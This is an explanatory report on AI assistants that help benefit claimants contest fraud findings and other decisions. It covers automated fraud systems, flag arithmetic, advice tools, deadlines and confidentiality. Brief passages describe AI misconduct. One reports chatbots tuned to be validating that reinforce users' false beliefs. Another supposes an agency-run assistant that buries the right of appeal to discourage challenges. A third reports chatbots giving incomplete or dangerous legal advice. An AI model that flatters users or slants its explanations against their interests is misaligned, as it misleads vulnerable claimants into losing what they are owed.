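In the Dutch system an official decided whether to accuse a parent of fraud, but Michigan's unemployment agency let software make the accusation. From October 2013 its MiDAS system compared claims with employers' wage reports, and sometimes spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It sent people an online questionnaire and could issue a fraud finding if they did not answer within ten days. Many no longer used the online account where it sent the questions. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment.

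The agency later reviewed 40,195 findings that the system had made alone up to August 2015, and concluded that about 34,000 of them, or 85%, were wrong. Staff had taken part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44% were wrong. Some demands reached $187,000, and some families went through eviction, homelessness or divorce as a result.

Claimants sued in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, arguing that the state had seized their wages and tax refunds without due process. The state replied that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit started when the state took the money rather than when it sent the fraud notice. In 2022 it held that the claimants could seek damages, and the state agreed to settle for $20 million, seven years after the first claimants had sued. Most people with a false fraud finding could not have waited that long for their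 money.

In its 2025 checks of travel records, Britain's HMRC stopped parents' child benefit before they could respond, though it did not formally accuse them of fraud. It later apologised and began giving parents a month to reply before suspending payment.

### The arithmetic of a fraud flag

A fraud detector can classify most people correctly even when most of the people it flags are innocent. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 800 people who committed fraud and 4,950 who didn't.

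| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not committing fraud | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 people flagged are guilty, or about 14%. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 5% of them produces more flags than the fraudsters do. An agency could therefore truthfully advertise its detector as "95% accurate on honest claimants" even though a flagged person is probably innocent.

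The flag raises the chance of fraud from 1% to 14%. That may well justify asking a question, but it does not justify stopping a family's income or demanding a penalty. The Dutch anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of the flagged people were guilty. For that to be true, one in five of all claimants would have to be committing fraud.

A further check can raise the share of flagged people who are guilty. Suppose the agency first compares the flags with payroll records, as HMRC did in its pilot, and this clears four-fifths of the innocent people and none of the guilty. That leaves 990 innocent and 800 guilty people, so about 45% of those still flagged are guilty.

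Real detectors vary, and agencies seldom publish the figures needed for this calculation. About 15% of the findings that MiDAS made alone survived review, which is close to the 14% in the example. For the matches that HMRC investigated, the figure was 38%. An assistant must not quote the 14% as though it described the claimant's own case, but it can use the same reasoning to ask how often the agency's flags are correct.

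### Requirements when the accusation is fraud

The assistant should first establish what the agency alleges. Officials may write of "irregularities" without making clear whether they think a document is missing, the amount is wrong or the person lied. These allegations need different answers, and a claimant who misunderstands the allegation may defend her honesty when the agency only wants an invoice, or send only an invoice when it has accused her of lying. If the agency will not specify the allegation, the assistant should help her ask in writing and keep a copy, because the refusal may become a ground of appeal. Anyone who may face prosecution needs a lawyer before answering questions about what they knew or intended.

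The assistant should then separate the flag from the conclusion officials drew from it. A high risk score means that an application resembles earlier incorrect ones. Someone still has to find an actual error, and a finding of fraud normally requires proof of intent as well. The assistant should ask what evidence the agency has of error and of intent, and whether officials considered an innocent explanation, such as a return journey that never entered the records. If the agency withdraws a debt or accusation, the assistant should ask it to remove any fraud marker from its other files.

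Proportionality is a separate argument that can help even when the claimant did make a mistake. The assistant should calculate what she would owe if the agency corrected only that mistake, and compare that amount with the demand. In the Dutch example, comparing €400 with €10,000 is more persuasive than a general plea of hardship. The assistant should also explain how immediate repayment would affect the household and ask for instalments where the law allows them.

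Sometimes the law itself blocks a claim. A Dutch parent who asked about proportionality in 2018 needed to know that the highest court had repeatedly rejected the argument and that she would probably lose. She also needed to know that lower courts had disagreed, and that an appeal would keep her case open if the interpretation changed. The assistant should therefore estimate the strength of the argument separately from its chance of success under current case law. The claimant should decide whether continuing is worth the cost and strain.

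When individual appeals keep failing for the same legal reason, the assistant should tell the claimant about organisations that can challenge the rule or the whole system. In February 2020 the Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that pooled personal data to flag possible welfare fraud, because the legislation violated the right to private life. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories*, the government soon backed a bill to allow even wider data sharing. The ruling stopped SyRI, but someone with a debt or a stopped payment would still have had to appeal individually.

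## Choosing what the assistant does and who controls it

The Dutch parents needed help with everything from reading a letter to judging whether an appeal was worthwhile. Designers have to decide how much of this work the assistant should do, and who may change its instructions or read what claimants tell it.

### Five levels of help

The assistant could explain the letter, advise on options, draft documents, file and track the case, or speak for the claimant. These tasks are listed roughly in order of how much the assistant does. As it does more, the claimant has less to do, but people have fewer chances to catch a mistake before it takes effect.

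An explanation of the agency's letter tells the claimant what the agency decided and what she has to do next. She still has the letter, so the assistant can show her the sentence that supports each point, and she or a friend can check it. A mistake can still be serious. If the assistant reads a decision as a routine request for information, she may never challenge it. The organisation that runs the service can test the assistant on the agency's standard letters, then have advisers check a sample of its explanations.

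Advice on options compares an internal review with a new claim, a repayment plan or doing nothing. A claimant can't easily spot a mistake in this advice, since she doesn't know about the option that the assistant left out. Bad advice may make her lose the right to appeal, or lead her to appeal when a tribunal could reduce her award. Wrongly telling her that she has no case can do more damage than a clumsy appeal letter. An adviser should therefore review the advice before the claimant takes any step she can't undo, including dropping the case.

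Drafting helps people who know what happened but struggle to write it down. The Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes two pilots in which debt advisers generated over 500 letters confirming advice they had given. More than 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed only two or three minutes of editing. An appeal letter is harder to draft because no adviser has already settled what it should say. If the assistant invents a detail, the claimant signs a false statement, which is especially dangerous when the agency suspects fraud. She should confirm every fact in the letter, and an adviser should check the legal argument.

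An assistant that files documents and tracks the case takes over the uploads, reminders and receipts, but it could also send the wrong version of a document or treat a failed upload as a success until the deadline has passed. The claimant should approve each submission. If no receipt arrives, the software should alert a person while there is still time to file another way.

An assistant that speaks for the claimant, on the phone or at a hearing, would help people who can't cope with call queues or officials. But it might concede a fact that she can't later take back, and a tribunal wants to hear from the claimant herself, for example about how far she can walk. If it does speak for her, a human representative should be present and able to interrupt. The assistant can give some of this help more safely by waiting in the queue and then handing her the call, or by preparing notes. In one of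 the chatbot conversations in JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a person whom a bailiff had contacted about council tax asked for "a script for me to say on the phone".

### Caddy, Advicenow and Frontline Q

Caddy is an AI assistant that answers advisers' questions and never communicates with clients. A British government team, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, developed it with a group of Citizens Advice offices in Greater Manchester. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how advisers use it. An adviser asks about a client's problem, and Caddy searches the government website GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's knowledge base, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor edits the draft and approves or rejects it. If the supervisor approves it, the adviser explains the answer to the client.

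Under the four rules Citizens Advice set for the service, clients always speak to a person, a supervisor reviews every answer, Caddy uses only approved sources, and advisers know when an answer comes from AI. According to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), the partners have since been working on a version for other advice organisations.

The government's project page, *Caddy*, reports results from a randomised trial. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the answers without revision, usually within about four minutes, and advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from over 1,000 calls, and that advisers with Caddy were one and a half times as likely as the control group to say they could resolve the client's problem. These figures rest on the judgement of advisers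 and supervisors, and a confident adviser can be wrong. They do not measure whether clients later received the right benefit. Supervisors also had to change or reject one answer in five, so without them Caddy would have passed on many weak answers.

This model can grow only as far as supervisors' time allows. Some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice was considering this for experienced staff. It also planned a bank of fully vetted answers that might one day go straight to clients. Vetted answers suit general questions, but they can't account for facts a client forgot to mention. Some of Caddy's weak drafts came from vague questions.

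Advicenow, a British legal information website, offers tools directly to claimants that produce letters challenging decisions on disability benefits, work capability and universal credit sanctions, as well as a submission for the tribunal. The claimant completes half-written sentences, guided by other people's examples, and sends the result herself. The fixed wording makes invented law unlikely, but the form can't detect when her answer contradicts the decision letter. Tech4Good Awards' *Advicenow* (2026) reports that the tools produced nearly 4,000 letters in the previous year.

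According to Advicenow's *Using personalised legal support tools*, 52% of survey respondents who had an outcome won a better award at internal review, compared with a national average of 23%. The figure comes from two surveys with only 19 and 57 responses. Chance probably doesn't explain so wide a gap, but satisfied users may have been more likely to reply, and people who finish a long form may have had stronger cases already. Advicenow tells users on the page for its *PIP Mandatory Reconsideration Request Letter Tool* that the tool "more than doubles your chances", but the surveys can't establish that.

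The tools may matter more for people who would otherwise give up. In the evaluation, 47% of respondents said they would not have challenged the decision without Advicenow's resources. An early summary, Advicenow's *use of our Mandatory Reconsideration tools more than doubles your chances*, put this figure at 22%, with another 17% who might have challenged the decision but would have put it off.

Frontline Q answers questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food benefit. Its users are community justice workers, such as librarians and health workers trained in a particular kind of legal problem. In July 2026 the nonprofit Frontline Justice and the software company Josef began extending it from Alaska to Arizona and Texas, as LawNext's *Frontline Justice and Josef Partner on Multi-State Rollout of AI* (2026) reports. Each state has its own version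 because the rules differ. According to ABA Journal's *Nonprofit, legal automation company design new AI tool to protect public benefits*, the answers draw on federal, state and local regulations, and legal aid lawyers oversee the tool.

Justice workers used to email a supervisor and wait up to 20 minutes for a simple answer, and sometimes days. They can now answer during the same call. That is too fast for a supervisor to approve each answer first, as supervisors do with Caddy, so quality depends on sources checked by lawyers and on the worker's two-to-three-hour training course. Workers can also add local knowledge, which spreads quickly once validated, as would any error that validation missed. One worker found a phone number that reliably reached a helpful official, and within days of its validation every justice worker in Alaska had it.

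Alaska's justice workers helped families obtain $23 million in food benefits before Frontline Q existed, so the figure does not measure the software's effect. Josef says the partners will expand to other benefits if the three-state model proves effective over six months.

Neither AI tool helps a claimant who can't find an adviser, and Advicenow's forms don't let her talk through her case. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is testing a chatbot that combines the two approaches for housing problems. It assesses a person's situation, gives tailored advice from approved sources and drafts letters to a landlord or council. The Centre's randomised trial measures whether fewer people go on to need homelessness help from their council, which is a more useful outcome than whether users liked the chatbot.

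### General chatbots and insurance appeals

JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in Britain between December 2025 and January 2026 to find out how people use general chatbots for legal help. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. These users asked about their rights, had the chatbot write letters or tone them down, and looked for reassurance. One pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

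These users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6% relied on the chatbot alone. They were also somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice. But they were younger and more often employed than non-users, so chatbots may do least for the people who most often need benefits advice. General chatbots also have no fixed set of approved sources. A post on the disability charity Scope's forum, *Using AI for benefit advice*, warns that chatbots' answers about universal credit may be out of date or apply to another part of the UK.

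In the United States, private companies and volunteers have built specialised tools for patients whose health insurer refuses to pay. Quartz describes Fight Health Insurance, a free website that drafts appeals. Counterforce Health also drafts appeals, and its assistant searches the patient's policy for the best argument, according to Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025). ProPublica's *Claim File Helper* generates a letter that patients can use to request the insurer's notes, call recordings and other records, which ProPublica advises them to get before they appeal. Vollers (2025) reports in *AI vs. AI* that Sheer Health uses both AI and people to explain bills for free, and charges for handling a dispute.

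GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) reports an approval rate of over 50% for appeals that use Counterforce's tools, compared with 40% for appeals generally. ABC11's *RTP-based company using AI to fight health insurance denials* reports that the company puts its rate at 70%. Neither figure comes from a comparison of similar patients, so success claims in this market call for caution.

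These tools can reuse the reasoning from earlier successful appeals, which could also help benefit claimants. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, gives the example of an insurer that requires an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI scan. If a Californian regulator has already overturned such a refusal, the model can use the regulator's reasoning in the patient's letter. This works only where decisions are public, which the early Robodebt rulings were not. Benefit claimants may also have to find all the evidence alone, whereas patients usually have a doctor who supports the treatment.

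### An assistant run by the agency

The best argument for letting the agency run the assistant is that it already has the case file. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes a broader case for building explanation into government. Agencies need expertise to deal with complex problems, but their complexity makes them hard for courts, legislators and the public to check. Caputo calls government action "scrutable" when outsiders can understand the reasons and evidence behind a decision and identify who is responsible for it. AI could make this easier by putting technical material into plain terms and pointing out the assumptions a conclusion depends on.

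Caputo would pair the technology with legal duties. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it uses in decisions, recording the system's purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. A change to the model that in effect amended the rule it applies would require a new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards, rather than to agency expertise in general.

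With these arrangements, an agency's assistant could open a claimant's file, show her that a debt was based on an annual income total, and pass her payslips to someone who could cancel the debt that day. An independent assistant would have to request the file and wait. Current government chatbots offer much less. According to Tax Adviser, GOV.UK Chat answers from general guidance without requiring users to prove who they are. Nicholl (2026) reports that Ian Jeffery, head of the Law Society of England and Wales, wants the government to add early legal guidance and routes to expert support. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Chatbots* describes early work on other public-facing assistants.

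In an appeal, however, the agency is the claimant's opponent. Its assistant could be accurate and still work against her, for example by explaining a formula at length and mentioning the right of appeal only in the last line. A fluent explanation can make a decision look final. If fewer people then appealed, managers might conclude that claimants now understood their decisions. An agency that had promised savings, as the agency behind Robodebt had, would have little reason to check whether that was true. If the agency had misread the law, its assistant would probably repeat the mistake.

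Claimants may also say less to the agency than to an adviser. In older research for the Scottish Government's *Social security experience panels*, people described feeling "on trial" when they dealt with Britain's benefits department. Someone who feels that way may not mention a partner who sometimes stays overnight, even though she needs advice about this.

It therefore makes sense for the agency and an independent organisation to divide the work. The agency should release the file, the calculation and the documentation of its models in a form that any assistant can read, and it may also offer its own explanations. The independent organisation should advise on whether and how to challenge the decision. Both can use the same software. For example, the team behind Caddy planned to pilot it in government departments as well as at Citizens Advice. Whichever organisation runs the assistant still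 chooses the sources, appoints the reviewers and keeps the records.

### What a duty of loyalty requires

Lawyers owe their clients competence, loyalty, confidentiality and communication, and the law generally protects what a client tells them. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of these protections applies to a chatbot. The operator of an independent assistant would have to create them through design and contracts.

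The assistant's instructions should put the claimant's interests ahead of those of the agency, the funder and the company that supplies the model. They should require the assistant to mention every available challenge, including weak ones, and leave the choice to the claimant. They should not include a target for reducing appeals. The operator should publish the instructions and every change to them. A loyal assistant must also be willing to disagree with the claimant. JUSTICE cites evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more likely to make mistakes and reinforce false beliefs.

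The way an assistant is funded can undermine good instructions. An agency that paid for each appeal avoided would reward the provider for discouraging people from appealing, while a fee for each appeal filed would encourage hopeless ones. Frontline Justice funds Frontline Q with grants and gives it to legal aid organisations free, though it's still considering how to sustain this as the service grows. Public money can work if a body other than the agency distributes it, over several years and without conditions on how cases end.

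The assistant should be able to collect the case file from the agency, but should send the agency only what the claimant has approved. It should ask her only for facts needed for her case. An immigration lawyer who reviewed transcripts for Escher and colleagues objected when a chatbot asked about overstayed visas, arrests and removals, because nothing protected the answers.

Supervisors need logs of the claimant's conversations with the assistant to find mistakes, but the logs may contain admissions that could hurt her. The independent operator should keep them, let her read them, delete them on a fixed date and give the agency no access. Reviewers can usually work from samples with names removed. A court may still order the operator to hand over a conversation that isn't covered by legal privilege, so the assistant should warn her before she discusses anything that could lead to prosecution.

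### Laws on who may give legal advice

Each US state sets its own rule against the unauthorised practice of law. In most states, anyone may generally provide legal information, but only a lawyer may give legal advice, which means applying the law to a particular person's situation, or draft legal documents for them. An assistant could therefore explain what an internal review is, but telling a claimant to request one because the agency averaged her income would be advice, so the rule can apply from the second level of the ladder upwards. Britain is more permissive about advice on benefits, which volunteers without legal qualifications routinely give to claimants.

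American law hasn't settled how the ban on practising law without a licence applies to software. In 1999 a federal court found that a program for writing wills and similar documents practised law, and Texas then exempted software that carries a disclaimer. In a pending case, *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT can't practise law because it is a tool, not a person.

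Escher and colleagues tested how often chatbots cross this line. They took 65 court rulings on the unauthorised practice of law, covering immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They rewrote each case as a first-person story followed by three requests, such as to draft a document, and gave these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Another language model then compared all 26,910 responses with criteria based on the judges' reasoning.

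Overall, 58.4% of the responses contained legal advice, with rates ranging from 20.3% for one of Meta's Llama models to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models gave it more often. Anthropic removed legal advice from the hazards in its published principles in January 2026. Its Claude Fable 5, released that June, had a rate 35.6 percentage points higher than the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The models recommended a lawyer or other outside help in 81% of responses, but did so less often after the first exchange.

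Four lawyers each reviewed ten chatbot conversations and found much of the advice incomplete, misleading or dangerous. Chatbots failed to ask about injuries that accident victims tend not to mention. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots suggested options such as bankruptcy without asking whether the person could afford to keep the home. A benefits assistant could fail in the same way if it drafted only the appeal a claimant asked for when she also needed to make a new claim.

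The audit doesn't show how good chatbots are at benefits advice, since none of the 65 cases concerned benefits. A response counted as a violation even if the advice was correct. The 40 conversations were too few to show how often chatbots give bad advice, and some used old models. The study also didn't compare the chatbots with the help people would otherwise have had.

The main argument for relaxing the rules is that many people otherwise get no help at all. Frontline Justice's *Let's unite to close the justice gap once and for all* argues that more lawyers won't solve the problem, because their number has quadrupled in 50 years while the shortage of help has worsened. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers file more complaints about unauthorised practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries each year. But they reject the assumption that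 a chatbot must be better than nothing, and cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI have worse results. Those people may have had weaker cases or less help from the start, so the evidence doesn't settle whether a chatbot is better than nothing.

The line between information and advice also doesn't match the risks well. Working out a claimant's deadline counts as advice because it applies the law to her situation, yet it's among the most useful things an assistant can do, and an adviser can check it in a minute. Telling her that most people in her position don't appeal would count as information, but it could discourage her from appealing and so lose her the benefit. Some reformers propose certifying legal software instead of banning it, which would let regulators set standards for each task. Escher and colleagues see some promise in specialised tools for tasks with a straightforward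 goal and process, such as clearing a criminal record.

In the meantime, an American operator can work with trained justice workers. Frontline Justice's chief executive told LawNext that 13 states and the District of Columbia now allow them, although ABA Journal's matching total includes programmes that are still only proposed. Elsewhere, the operator can place the assistant under a legal aid organisation whose lawyers review the advice. A claimant who can't reach a justice worker or such an organisation before her deadline would still get only general information.

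## First contact: deadlines, urgent need and risk

Whoever runs it, the assistant first has to find out how long the claimant has left to act. Some people leave the envelope unopened for weeks before asking for help, and a good case can fail because the deadline was missed. The first conversation should therefore be short. The assistant should read the notice, make sure the deadline isn't missed and ask whether anyone is in immediate trouble, leaving the case against the decision for later.

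### Reading the notice

The claimant photographs every page of the letter. In universal credit cases she may have to copy a message from her online account, because the department doesn't always send a letter. The assistant picks out what the agency decided, the date, the sum, the law it relied on and the deadline. It shows her the sentence behind each item and asks her to confirm it. If an item is missing, it records the gap rather than guessing. According to Citizens Advice's *Challenging a benefit decision*, a British decision letter must state how long the person has to ask for a review, so if the assistant can't find the deadline, a page may be missing.

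She can also catch mistakes that the software can't. She may have uploaded a reminder, or the second of two letters, so it helps to ask whether she has had an earlier letter about the same money. One letter may also contain several decisions, such as the end of an award, a debt and a penalty, and challenging one may leave the others in place.

Ordinary program code should calculate the deadline for a challenge, so that the same letter always produces the same date. If the letter and the legal rule give different dates, the assistant should use the earlier one.

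### A short filing to protect the deadline

A protective filing is a brief challenge that meets the minimum requirements and stops the time limit from running out. Mental Health & Money Advice lists what a universal credit claimant needs to include when asking for mandatory reconsideration: the date of the decision, specific reasons for disagreeing, and her name, address and National Insurance number, along with any supporting evidence. A few sentences are enough, and the evidence can follow:

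> I ask for mandatory reconsideration of your decision of 5 October 2026 that I must repay £1,140. I disagree because you counted wages for July that I did not receive. I am collecting my payslips and will send them.

The claimant must have confirmed the reason, and the letter should include only what is necessary. She can add arguments later but may find it hard to take back a wrong statement.

Before sending anything, the assistant should ask whether the person already receives part of the benefit and could lose it, whether the agency has mentioned fraud, and whether anyone they fear can see their post or online account. Any of these could make even a short filing risky. The questions take a minute, but gathering documents can take weeks and should not delay the filing.

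Sefton Council says claimants can ask for a reconsideration by phone, in writing or, for Universal Credit, through the online journal. The journal has the advantage of leaving a dated copy. On the phone, an official may explain the decision and take the claimant's polite reply as agreement. Age UK's *How to challenge a benefit decision* therefore advises people to make clear that they still want the reconsideration and a written decision.

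### A letter that arrived late

The British rule comes from the Decisions and Appeals Regulations (2013), which cover universal credit, PIP and two other benefits. Under regulation 5, the department must receive the request within one month of notifying the claimant of the decision. Citizens Advice tells people to count from the day the department sent the decision.

Suppose the department posts a decision on Monday 5 October 2026, so the one-month deadline is Thursday 5 November. The postman leaves the letter with a neighbour, and the claimant opens it on 26 October, with ten days left. Her request has to arrive by 5 November, so posting it the evening before would risk missing the deadline. She should file it through her journal on the day she opens the letter.

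She might prefer to ask for more time to find her payslips. An earlier version of the Citizens Advice guide warns that she may find it harder to get a reconsideration if the department doesn't extend the deadline and she misses it. If she files before finding the payslips, she doesn't need the extension.

Now suppose the neighbour was away and she receives the letter on 12 November, a week too late. She should still file that day and ask for an extension in the same message. Regulation 6 of the same Regulations allows the department to extend the time only if the request meets every condition on a list. Mental Health & Money Advice summarises the practical test: she needs a good reason for the delay, must have asked as soon as she could, and must ask less than 13 months after the decision. In this example, the 13 months end on 5 November 2027. The government's own guidance, *Challenge a benefit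 decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, gives a hospital stay and a bereavement as examples of good reasons, and tells late applicants to phone first. She could add:

> My request is late because the post went to a neighbour who was away. I received your letter today, 12 November, and ask you to extend the time limit.

A short note from the neighbour would support this. She shouldn't use the 13 months as a reason to wait, because a longer delay needs a stronger explanation.

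The department may also refuse an extension for the wrong reason. In *KU v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026), a couple had given incorrect information about their caring responsibilities, so their universal credit left out an amount for carers. They asked for a revision late, the department refused to extend the time, and the first tribunal dismissed the appeal. The Upper Tribunal allowed a further appeal because the first tribunal had applied the wrong regulation on extending time. An assistant should check which rule the agency used before telling anyone that a late request is hopeless.

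If the reconsideration fails, the claimant has one month from the date on the reconsideration notice to appeal. Citizens Advice says a late appeal form should explain the delay and why the decision matters, for example how much the money would change each week. The tribunal asks the department whether it objects to the late appeal, and if it does, the tribunal decides whether to accept the appeal before looking at the facts. Even after 13 months, the claimant can ask the department to change the original decision if she can show the department made a mistake.

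Missing a later deadline can also end an appeal. The tribunal can strike out a case if the claimant doesn't do something it has asked for, such as sending a document. It warns her first, and if it strikes out the case, she normally has one month to ask for it to be reinstated. The assistant should keep a calendar for the whole case and alert a person when the claimant stops replying.

### Food, rent, medicine and safety

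Once the filing is in, the assistant asks whether the claimant has food for the next few days, could lose her home, can get her medicine and is safe. If someone is in immediate danger, the assistant deals with that before the filing. A claimant who has run out of food needs a food bank or an emergency payment this week, even if she wins her appeal in nine months.

The assistant should then find out whether the old payments can continue. In the American food benefit SNAP, a household generally keeps its previous amount until the ruling if it requests a hearing within the period stated in the notice, which is at least ten days, and its certification period hasn't expired. If the household loses, it has to repay the difference, and the assistant has to explain this risk before the household accepts the money. The assistant also has to check whether the deadline for keeping payments is shorter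 than the deadline for requesting a hearing, because a request may be valid but arrive too late to keep the payments going.

A claimant who disputes a debt can ask the agency in writing to stop deductions during the dispute. Where no law requires the agency to stop, she can ask for smaller instalments and show what she has left after rent and food. She should state in her letter that she is paying under protest and does not accept that she owes the money.

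A claimant may get money sooner by making a new claim alongside the appeal. Citizens Advice says a change such as worse health or a drop in income can justify a new claim. A British claimant who then wins the appeal gets arrears only up to the date of the new claim. If the new award is too low, she has to challenge it separately.

A routine appeal form can put someone in danger. When a claimant appeals a decision about a joint claim with a partner or former partner, the British tribunal service usually sends that person details of the appeal. A claimant who doesn't want the other person to know her address has to ask the service to keep it confidential when she sends the form. An assistant therefore needs to ask about safety before it submits the form.

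### When a person has to take over

Some cases should go to a human the same day, however capable the software is.

The assistant should refer a claimant who may face prosecution for fraud straight to a lawyer, because even her conversation with the assistant could become evidence. If the deadline is about to pass, the assistant can help her file a statement that she disputes the decision, without giving her account of what happened.

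Cases with possible immigration consequences also need a specialist. A person whose visa bars her from public benefits might win a dispute over a debt but reveal in the process that she broke the conditions of her stay. Once it is clear that her immigration status matters, the assistant should stop asking about it and find her an immigration adviser.

Distress is harder to judge, because fear is normal in these disputes. Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* reports that users in the JUSTICE survey told chatbots they felt "lost and powerless", and some asked directly for emotional support. Sending all of them to a crisis line would drive many away and overload the line. But if someone writes that her family would be better off without her, the assistant should ask plainly whether she is thinking of killing herself. If she is, it should connect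 her to a trained person and stay in the conversation until that person answers. The deaths that followed Robodebt notices justify treating such a remark as an emergency, even when the rest of the message is about a payslip.

The assistant can't assess a person's mental capacity. In England and Wales, the law presumes that adults can make their own decisions. The test is whether a person can understand, retain and weigh up the relevant information and communicate a choice, and a diagnosis alone doesn't show that they can't. If a claimant gives contradictory instructions or can't say what the appeal is about after several simple explanations, an adviser should speak to her. The department can appoint someone to act for a person who can't manage a claim, and the appointee can then appeal.

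A claimant may be under coercion if a second person seems to be taking part in the conversation. For example, the messages may switch from "I" to "she", or someone may insist that the benefit be paid into a different account. Many helpers are honest relatives, so the assistant should not accuse anyone. It should arrange for an adviser to speak to the claimant alone, through a contact route the other person doesn't control.

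### What the handover contains

In a November 2026 parliamentary answer, *Social Security Benefits* (Smart and Timms, 2026), the British government directs claimants to free help from local authorities, Citizens Advice and other independent organisations. This list is a start, but claimants still have to phone each one and repeat their story, and some local Citizens Advice offices cannot represent people at hearings.

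When the assistant refers a claimant to an adviser, it should prepare a handover that the adviser can read in two minutes. The handover starts with the reason for the referral, the next deadline and any filing already made, with the receipt. It then gives the decision letter, a short account in the claimant's own words, and a list of what she has said about food, rent, medicine and safety. The adviser also needs to know which facts she has confirmed, which the assistant inferred, what the assistant has advised so far, and which questions nobody has asked yet. Her language, any disability that affects communication, and a safe time and way to reach her are just as important.

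She should see the handover and agree to it before the assistant sends it, unless there is an immediate threat to life. In a fraud case, it should include the letter and the deadline but leave out her account of events, which the lawyer can take from her directly. The assistant remains responsible for the deadline until a named person has accepted the case, because otherwise each side may assume the other is tracking it.

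### Consent and confidentiality

For the first filing, the assistant needs the letter, the claimant's contact details and National Insurance number, and one reason for the dispute. It doesn't need her medical history yet. It should ask separately for permission to store the conversation, send the filing, share the case with an adviser and reuse the transcript for testing. She must be able to refuse the reuse of her transcript and still get help.

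The assistant should also tell the claimant where the operator keeps her records and when it deletes them, without promising more than the operator can deliver. Deletion was an issue in *Airbnb v. Tillman*, which a Kansas federal magistrate judge decided on 2 December 2026. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes how Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case, let an AI program work in a folder that held Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. The judge ruled that giving the program access amounted to submitting the files to it, which the court's protective order forbade unless Tillman first certified certain safeguards in writing. Tillman could delete his own copies but admitted that he couldn't vouch for the provider's backups. An assistant on a claimant's computer should open only the files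 she selects and check whether a court or tribunal has restricted their use.

### Whether the other side can demand the conversation

Confidentiality is a promise not to pass information on. Legal privilege is a right to withhold it even when an opponent or a court asks, and it mainly protects communications with a lawyer. An operator can promise confidentiality in its terms of service, but it can't create privilege that way.

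American courts began to rule on conversations with AI in February 2026. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), an executive charged with defrauding investors had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his defence. Agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Judge Rakoff held that prosecutors could read them because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data to third parties including government regulators, and Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff left open whether the result would have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude.

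People without lawyers have mostly done better in civil cases, relying on the work product rule, which protects material prepared for litigation. On the day Rakoff announced his ruling, a Michigan judge refused to make a self-represented woman hand over her ChatGPT material. Paul, Weiss' *Federal courts reach different outcomes* quotes the judge as saying that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one doesn't disclose anything to an opponent. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* attributes the split to the user's role, since someone who conducts her own case is both party and advocate, while Heppner had lawyers and acted without them.

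The closest of these cases to a benefits dispute is *Tym v. Cerno*, listed in Charlotin's database of rulings on AI and disclosure. A man representing himself was suing New Mexico's Health Care Authority, and the court held in April that the work product rule could protect prompts he had used to prepare his filings. The court limited its reasoning to "this case only". In October a Florida court rejected blanket protection. The law firm Crowell (2026) reports that the defendant must show, document by document, that he prepared the material for litigation.

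These decisions all come from trial-level judges, and none binds other courts. They also concern court proceedings, whereas most benefit disputes go to agency hearings or tribunals with their own rules on evidence. A claimant representing herself has a reasonable argument for keeping her conversations with the assistant private, but the assistant can't guarantee that the argument will succeed. Anyone facing prosecution should assume that investigators may read what they type.

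The main British statement is stricter, but it concerns lawyers. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration adviser admitted putting client emails and Home Office decision letters into ChatGPT. The tribunal said that uploading such letters to an "open source" tool like ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. It accepted closed tools for tasks such as summarising. Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution* calls this the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on AI and privilege. Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that what technically happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read the remark. The tribunal's reasoning is open to challenge because an ordinary upload to ChatGPT doesn't publish the document on the web, but an operator would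 be unwise to rely on this argument when handling a claimant's letters.

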